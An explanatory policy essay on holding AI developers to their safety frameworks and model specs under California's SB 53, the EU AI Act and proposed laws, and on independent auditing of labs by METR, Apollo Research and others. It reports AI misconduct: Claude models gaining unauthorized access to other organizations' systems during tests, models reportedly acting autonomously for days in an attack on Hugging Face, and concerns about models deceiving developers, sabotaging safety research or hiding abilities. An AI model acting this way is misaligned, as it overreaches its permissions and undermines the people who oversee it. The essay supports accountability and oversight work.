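The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out risk levels and the safeguards for each. The Midas Project, the AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

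OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

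This defense had two weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgment. It also published the clarification only when it released the model, so outsiders had no chance to object before the model reached customers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

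The argument resumed in July after the attack on Hugging Face, in which models reportedly operated on their own for days. Even under OpenAI's narrower reading, models with that much autonomy would seem to need the disputed safeguards, and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where those safeguards were. The attack involved newer models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February.

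The attack also raised the more serious question of whether OpenAI's models had reached "critical", a higher level in its framework at which the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the models appeared to have reached it. Johnston agreed but noted that the definition refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and said it was conducting a review.

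In August OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached a critical threshold, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could put stronger security controls in place. This is good evidence that the framework affects what OpenAI does, though pausing some work isn't obviously the same as halting development.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such a claim should be easier to settle than one about a model's autonomy, because anyone can check whether a document was published, while only the company can fully test the model.

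That month California subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state laws. No court appears to have ruled on either of the Midas Project's allegations.

### Who decides what a framework means?

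SB 53 gives no agency the job of interpreting a framework before a dispute reaches court. The developer interprets it first, when deciding whether to release a model. The attorney general then interprets it when deciding whether to sue. A judge settles its meaning only if there is a lawsuit.

Existing law offers several approaches to an ambiguous text. California courts can read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. Under deception law, a court would ask what a reasonable reader would understand. But courts tend to narrowly interpret laws that impose penalties, and OpenAI could argue that it shouldn't be penalized for choosing one of two plausible meanings. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act liberally, but doesn't specify whether they should interpret a company's framework liberally too.

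Interpreting an unclear framework against the developer seems best. OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them at any time by publishing a new version and a justification. If it had added the condition about autonomy before the release, critics could have attacked the policy openly. Interpreting frameworks this way would encourage developers to write down their exceptions in advance, which is better for the public than announcing them when they need them.

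Good faith would only partly protect OpenAI. The exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements applies to the ban on misleading statements, but not to the duty to comply. A developer that sincerely misread its own framework could still have violated the law, although a court might reduce the penalty.

It is also unclear whether a clarification counts as a change. If OpenAI's explanation materially narrowed the framework, SB 53 required the company to publish a modified framework and justify the change. If the explanation only stated what the text already meant, the company had no such duty. The company is the first to decide which of these applies, so it can change its framework in practice and call the change an interpretation. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to add any interpretation they rely on to the framework itself before releasing the model.

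### The European requirement for a spec

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice extends the same approach to model specs. Signing is voluntary, but the code explains how developers can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which requires a spec, and Meta refused to sign. Under EU guidelines, developers that don't sign must explain how their own measures comply with the act, for example by comparing them with the code.

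Under Measure 7.1, signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" must give the EU's AI Office a description of how they intend those models to behave. This category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The description must include the model's principles, how it should prioritize principles and instructions when they conflict, the topics it should refuse to help with, and its system prompt.

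The code doesn't say how detailed any of this has to be. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, starts from the requirement's likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards suit the risks. He argues that an adequate spec would do four things:

- **Include every intended behavior that significantly affects systemic risk.** An earlier version of Claude's constitution had no principles on how independently a model should act, although this affects the risk of losing control of it.
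- **Give enough detail to settle significant doubts.** A rule against helping people obtain biological weapons doesn't tell the AI Office whether the model may provide general facts about them.
- **Explain how to resolve the important conflicts.** OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 800 possible conflicts between pairs of principles, so a developer couldn't reasonably discuss them all.
- **Provide the system prompt for each of the developer's own products.** Grok 4's chat product, for example, had an instruction about political questions that was missing from its API prompt.

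Chan suggests checking for omissions by comparing the spec with other evidence. A company that advertises its model's ability to work alone for hours presumably has intentions about autonomy, and the spec should include them. The AI Office could also compare the system prompts it receives with those that outsiders have extracted from the products, though extracted prompts aren't always reliable.

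His reading has no official force, and the requirement has limits even if the AI Office adopts that reading. Developers submit the spec as part of a report to the AI Office, so users may never see it. Rules unrelated to systemic risk can stay vague. The measure also concerns what a developer intends, so a developer isn't in breach just because its model fails to follow the spec, but it would be in a much worse position if it had submitted one set of principles and trained the model on another.

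The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on August 2, 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone over a spec.

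| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Document | Safety framework | Safety framework | Safety framework and model report, including a spec |
| Main reader | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
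| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The maximum EU fine for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, much larger than the maximum in California. Developers' documents under EU law also cover more of a model's behavior than those under California law, which are about catastrophic risk. But the EU documents are confidential, so a user who wants to know how a model should behave learns more from the California ones, which are public.

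### How a developer can lawfully weaken its framework

A legal duty to follow a published framework covers a commitment only while the framework contains it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how much a company can remove without breaking the law. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

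Anthropic published the new text and its reasons for the change. SB 53 requires no more than that, even when a developer changes a framework the law covers. The reasons don't have to be good, and the new framework doesn't have to be as protective as the old one. Nobody had to approve the change, and the attorney general cannot reject it.

SB 53's rule on modifications may not have applied to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the California law, and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. A developer can therefore make cautious commitments in a document for the regulator and more ambitious ones in a document for the public, and the law requires it to follow only the first document. Anthropic still can't mislead people about the Responsible Scaling Policy,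 because SB 53 bans any misleading statement by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk.

A developer can also relax its safeguards without violating its framework, if the framework permits it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's reasoning deserves some weight, because the public would gain little from forcing it to keep a promise to pause if the pause merely handed the lead to a less careful rival. But a company facing strong competition would make the same argument if it simply wanted to move faster, and outsiders can't easily tell the two cases apart. Requiring developers to publish a weaker framework 60 days before relying on it would help, because customers, employees and legislators could respond while the old promise still applied.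 Changes that tighten a framework could take effect immediately.

### Commitments to attorneys general

OpenAI can't change some of its promises just by publishing a new version. It began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise how charitable assets are used. When OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object.

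Both attorneys general obtained commitments in return. On questions of safety and security, the new company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. According to OpenAI, this committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general about significant changes in its governance.

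These commitments bind OpenAI more firmly than a framework does because there is another party to them. To abolish the committee's power, OpenAI would have to persuade two public officials or risk a lawsuit. The commitments are also less specific than a framework. They determine who decides whether a model is safe and what those people may consider, but not what they should decide, so the committee can still approve an unsafe model.

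Other states couldn't easily copy the arrangement for other developers. OpenAI made these promises because it wanted something the attorneys general could obstruct. Google and Meta were never charities, so no attorney general has had the same opportunity with them. A government could create similar leverage by making commitments a condition of a merger approval, a public contract or a data center permit.

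### Proposals to require published specs

No US law yet requires developers to publish a model spec. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, has drafted a federal bill that would. The bill, set out in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, would make developers of widely used language models publish how they intend the models to behave, their system instructions, and any political or other biases they have imposed. They would also have to explain what they change for children. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would separately have to publish safety plans.

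The two thresholds are sensible. Character.AI had many users but probably a modest research budget, so it would have had to publish a spec but not a safety plan. Safe Superintelligence, which is developing very advanced AI without selling a product, would have to publish only a safety plan.

Ball defines a spec as a "comprehensive, authoritative, and contemporaneous" document. OpenAI's spec might not have qualified as contemporaneous in October 2025, when it lagged behind a change to ChatGPT. The bill would let developers decide what their specs say and rely on existing law, including consumer protection law, when developers cause harm.

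Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is closer to SB 53. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and certify that they had done so. They would also have to name an officer responsible for compliance and keep old versions of the framework for at least five years. If the retention rule also covered specs, it would help in disputes like the one over Adam Raine's death. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but developers would first have 30 days to correct the problem.

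That correction period would greatly reduce the incentive to comply. A developer that skipped a test could wait until someone noticed, run the test within a month and apparently pay nothing. L, the loss from being caught in the earlier formula, would fall close to zero for any breach the company could repair. A correction period makes sense for a missing page on a website but not for releasing a dangerous model, which nobody can undo. SB 53 has no such period.

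SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, which they can do because a framework describes the company's own actions, such as running tests. Applying the same duty to specs would work badly, because a spec mostly describes how a model should behave, and every model sometimes fails to follow it. If each failure were a violation, all developers would be in breach every day, and they would respond by publishing very little. A better law would require developers to train their models toward the published spec, test whether the models follow it and report the results. It could also treat secret instructions that contradict the spec as a violation.

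### Objections to mandatory publication

Johnston, who accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, thinks the law requires very little. He said developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it. Requiring minimum content, such as Chan's four criteria, would make it harder for developers to respond by promising less, but it would also move the state closer to writing the rules itself.

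In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI called for the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could protect large companies by raising costs for smaller ones, but allowed that they might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law's $500 million threshold addresses much of this concern, provided legislators keep it.

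Perault also raises cost in *AI Model Facts*, published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. His other argument is constitutional. Under the First Amendment, a government can generally make companies disclose commercial information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty isn't too burdensome. Other disclosure requirements face a stricter test, and California has lost two relevant cases. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court objected to making companies assess how their services might harm children. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content, because the reports would convey the companies' views on contested political topics.

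The second case is a problem for Ball's bill. Whether a system prompt contains a certain sentence is a factual matter that a developer could simply state, but describing the model's "biases" would require the developer to make a political judgment about its own product. A law that asked only for the instructions and principles a developer actually uses would be easier to defend. It could still be challenged, because a company's principles on abortion or immigration are controversial. The duty to follow a published framework is less of a problem because it regulates what the company does.

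Perault would instead require a short fact sheet with items such as a model's release date, supported languages and benchmark scores. SB 53 already requires some of these. They are useful, but a user could not learn from them whether ChatGPT is supposed to flatter people.

A pending case may show how far these precedents reach. xAI has challenged a different California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* warns that the case could still invalidate or weaken AI transparency laws across the country. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records that the institute filed a brief in July 2026 defending the need for such laws. The Open Markets Institute, which joined a brief on the same side, argues that xAI has not shown any violation of the First Amendment. Even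 a win for California wouldn't settle every objection to SB 53, because that law concerns safety plans, some of which involve predictions about risk.

Federal law could also displace state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The executive order behind the FTC's steering proposal also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to displace one.

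Congress has so far been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) announced that 36 state attorneys general opposed it, and Congress left it out. Ball's bill would create permanent federal disclosure duties in exchange for a three-year ban on new state laws in four areas, including disclosure by AI developers. If Congress had passed the bill in autumn 2025, it might have blocked the RAISE Act.

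Such a trade would give developers a single set of rules. It would give the public a right to see specs in every state, but could remove state laws that require developers to follow their safety plans, unless the federal law included an equivalent. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a requirement to publish specs or a general override of state AI laws. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and any bill still pending in Congress will lapse when the current term ends two days later.

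## Independent auditors

An attorney general can't tell from a published safety framework whether the company ran the tests it describes, so someone with access to the company has to check. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, so audits of AI developers are still mostly voluntary. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises, on terms the companies had a large part in setting.

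### What an auditor can see

Ordinary outside testing starts with a model that the developer supplies. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with outside teams using their own methods to assess a particular ability in early versions of a model. SpecEval needed no special access. Tests like these measure how a model answers, but they can't establish whether the company followed its own rules in building it.

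An auditor can examine training records, which show what the developer rewarded and whether that conflicts with the spec. Internal policies show who may edit a system prompt and who must approve changes. Staff can explain what the documents leave out. "They help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

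Unreleased versions matter because a model can do damage before it is released. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development.

Preparing for an audit can also reveal problems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, which had not yet examined anything. They came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and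 found no others as serious (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

### An audit from claim to follow-up

An auditor checking OpenAI's promise about system messages and objectivity would follow six steps: claim, criterion, evidence, finding, publication and follow-up.

The claim covers only system messages, so OpenAI could train a bias into the weights and still pass the audit. An auditor who lets the company choose the claim may verify something true but unimportant. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI companies make many claims fit for auditing, because they don't state risks in a structured, standardized form that anyone could cleanly verify. She is writing about loss of control, where the science is young, and the wording of a system message is much easier to check.

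Next the auditor needs a criterion for what counts as a breach. It might read the promise's words "compromise objectivity" as "tells the model to favor a company, party or cause without informing the user". Some cases would still be hard to judge, such as an instruction to prefer official health advice. The auditor should settle these before seeing the evidence, because afterward both sides will know which reading would result in a pass.

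The auditor would request every system message OpenAI used in the period, the record of who approved each one, and interviews with the people who wrote them. The main danger is that the set of messages would be incomplete. Anthropic missed some of its own transcripts by accident, and a dishonest company could leave some out on purpose. Sampling could also miss a problem, since if OpenAI used 400 versions in a year and ten contained a hidden bias, a random sample of 40 would miss all ten about a third of the time. System messages are short enough for the auditor to read them all, and attestation could help confirm that they were the ones in use.

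An auditor's finding should state how sure the auditor is. Financial auditors have standard forms for this, which let them approve the accounts, approve them with exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they couldn't get enough evidence. AI evaluators mostly write in free prose, and a reader can easily take "we found no violation" to mean that there wasn't one.

The company's interests and the public's diverge most over publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators had the right to disclose this, and they listed which important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Replying for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial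 Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to supply the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Chan suggests that a developer could redact less from documents it sends to a government customer than from those it publishes, but Anthropic gave this committee no more than it gave the public.

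Whether an audit leads to changes depends on the company's willingness to act. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to outside reviews, though the evaluators couldn't have forced them to change anything. METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it didn't support its own conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one, promising another if the final public text differed in important ways. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. When they started, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

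### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about it.

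Anthropic gives METR's six-person team equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

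Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would get employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations, each with a defined scope: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
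|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Its risk assessments, with any narrow redactions Anthropic requires |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls in training, tests or internal use | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
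| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman's promise is a small example of how commitments soften. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and the choice of partners, but points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, without mentioning Altman's. Under the accord, which Anthropic also signed, companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, a much easier promise to keep than Altman's.

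The auditors have little time and restricted contact with staff. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

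Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from rumor, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the most awkward evidence from interviews. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

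Nobody at Transluce is taking payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it shouldn't need a developer's fees. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators that hold its equity or depend on it financially. Goodfire is the exception. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, which may well make models safer but isn't an audit.

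A company can withdraw an auditor's access. Transluce decided in advance to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI executives and then to the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which will also receive its complete, unredacted findings. These arrangements give Transluce more protection than most evaluators have had, but they don't guarantee that its work will continue. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Throwing METR out would damage Anthropic's reputation, and the damage would be greatest if METR could immediately explain what it had been examining.

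### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of examiners who work inside a bank, but METR's best-known review of the company came from a much weaker position. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment Anthropic hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from problems it knows about.

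Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without the access Anthropic announced on October 15, and described their review as relatively lightweight.

The auditors' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards. That reason holds only while the models' abilities stay limited, and each new Claude model is more capable than the last. The auditors also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

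The internal report also contained examples, left out of the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that the omitted examples counted against the monitoring, but can't judge how strongly.

Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. To its credit, it did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues reported that they hadn't changed any conclusion during the company's checks before publication. But a right to veto still undermines the reviews that are published, because the public sees only those a company allowed. If a developer blocked one review in five, the remaining four would look better than the full set, and outsiders wouldn't know to discount them. The new terms remove that problem for METR's work at Anthropic.

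### Lessons from Facebook and Enron

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to have an outside professional assess its privacy program every two years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica. PwC didn't flag this in its assessment, and most of the public found out from newspapers in March 2018.

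In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the privacy lawyer Megan Gray explained why such a failure was possible. The orders called for assessments, which could rely heavily on management's statements about its own controls. An assessor could confirm that Facebook had a procedure for supervising apps without finding out what the apps did with people's data.

When the FTC tightened the order in 2019, it required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC also gained the power to approve and remove the assessor. An AI auditor who checks only whether a developer has a testing policy would repeat PwC's mistake.

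Congress tightened the rules on auditor independence after Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company the year before and $27 million from other work for it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors of public companies from selling their clients most consulting services, required lead partners to rotate every five years, and set up a board to inspect auditors. Auditors also can't own shares in a client. When a public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company generally has to report this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. No similar rule would require Anthropic or OpenAI to explain an evaluator's departure.

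By these standards, METR's position is mixed. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to step aside. Gyges concludes that METR is not meaningfully independent. The October review is evidence against the strongest version of this charge, since METR sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence while the company held a veto. The review doesn't fully answer the charge, because friendship could affect what an evaluator chooses to look for as well as what it writes. The field is also small, and banning all such ties might leave very few people able to do the work.

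Even Sarbanes-Oxley left companies paying their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) suggests that this makes audits less honest. It describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from pay. Still, a similar system would suit AI fairly well. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors.

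### Proposed standards and existing laws

The word "audit" can mean anything from an afternoon of document review to a permanent on-site presence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop common standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues define auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

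Under the four proposed AI Assurance Levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word as the level rises. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, which might make it strong enough to support an international treaty.

OpenAI's six-week pilot with Transluce would presumably rank near the bottom. METR's access at Anthropic goes deeper, but six people would still struggle to catch a large company that was determined to hide something. The levels rate the thoroughness of the audit, not the safety of the developer, so a company could fail a very thorough audit. Marketing departments may be tempted to present a high level as evidence of safety.

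A more modest standard, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If every evaluator did this, readers could at least compare their arrangements.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their legal duties and the commitments they make under voluntary codes of conduct. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and in the previous 12 months it can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit. Unlike the AI agreements, the Act also requires follow-up. If the report is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or justify not following a recommendation.

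The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires less. Signatories must generally have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search and can't find qualified evaluators. The evaluators test the model and needn't examine the company.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows how easy an audit requirement can be to ignore. Since July 2023, the city has barred employers from using these tools without an independent bias audit from the past year and a published summary of it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation.

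A legislature could instead reward developers that submit to audits. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defense in some injury lawsuits. That defense would be valuable to a company in OpenAI's position, but it would also give developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and users injured by a wrongly certified model could go uncompensated.

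### Auditing a model that keeps changing

New York's hiring audits remain valid for a year even if the software changes the next day. This problem would be worse with AI developers. If a developer changed its model every week, the version covered by an annual audit would be in use for about 2% of the year.

Current reviews already arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. Taking nearly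 four months to confirm an early warning removes much of its value.

Auditing every version in full wouldn't solve this. If each audit took six weeks, as Transluce's pilot did, a developer with weekly releases would have six audits running at any time, and each would finish after the model it covered had been replaced five times.

Alternatively, the auditor could record hashes of the weights, system prompt and settings, and rerun a smaller, fixed set of private prompts whenever a hash changes. At 585 graded answers a week, enough to detect a fall in adherence from 98% to 95%, testing a single rule would take about 30,000 answers a year and produce two or three false alarms.

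Each new version has to be compared with the version the auditor examined in depth, not with last week's. Suppose adherence falls by half a percentage point a week. Detecting the first drop would take about 13,800 answers per version, so weekly comparisons would probably miss it and the later ones too. After six weeks adherence has fallen three points, which 585 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect. The trigger must also be automatic. If the developer decides which changes are important enough to report, it can describe an awkward one as maintenance, much as it can describe a change to its framework as a clarification.

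Continuous monitoring can catch failures that don't set off a trigger. A model can start to fail without any change to its files, because users find new ways to use it or conversations grow longer. But unlike a test on invented prompts, monitoring requires the auditor either to examine people's private conversations or to rely on the developer's own monitoring, which then needs its own audit. METR found weaknesses in the monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Auditors who stay at a company for years may also come to see things its way, which is why US bank regulators rotate their lead examiners.

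For most promises in a spec, automatic tests after each change are probably enough. Continuous monitoring makes more sense where one failure could be disastrous, or where the company is already running agents internally before a release would trigger tests. Both work better alongside an audit of the process for making changes, which stays valid longer than a test of any one model. A precedent from business software is the SOC 2 Type 2 report, for which an accountant checks whether a company's controls operated properly over several months. Customers who need assurance for the weeks since then often get a "bridge letter" stating that nothing material has changed. The company writes that letter itself, so it would be the weakest part of the arrangement for a developer that changes its model every week.

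Attestation could replace the company's letter with technical proof, but much work remains. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving AVERI in which Google tried to make Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite verifiable. Some proprietary code stayed closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and verified the proof, so outsiders still had to trust Google. The estimated computing overhead was under 5%. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, and a developer that ships new code every week would have to pay for the review repeatedly.
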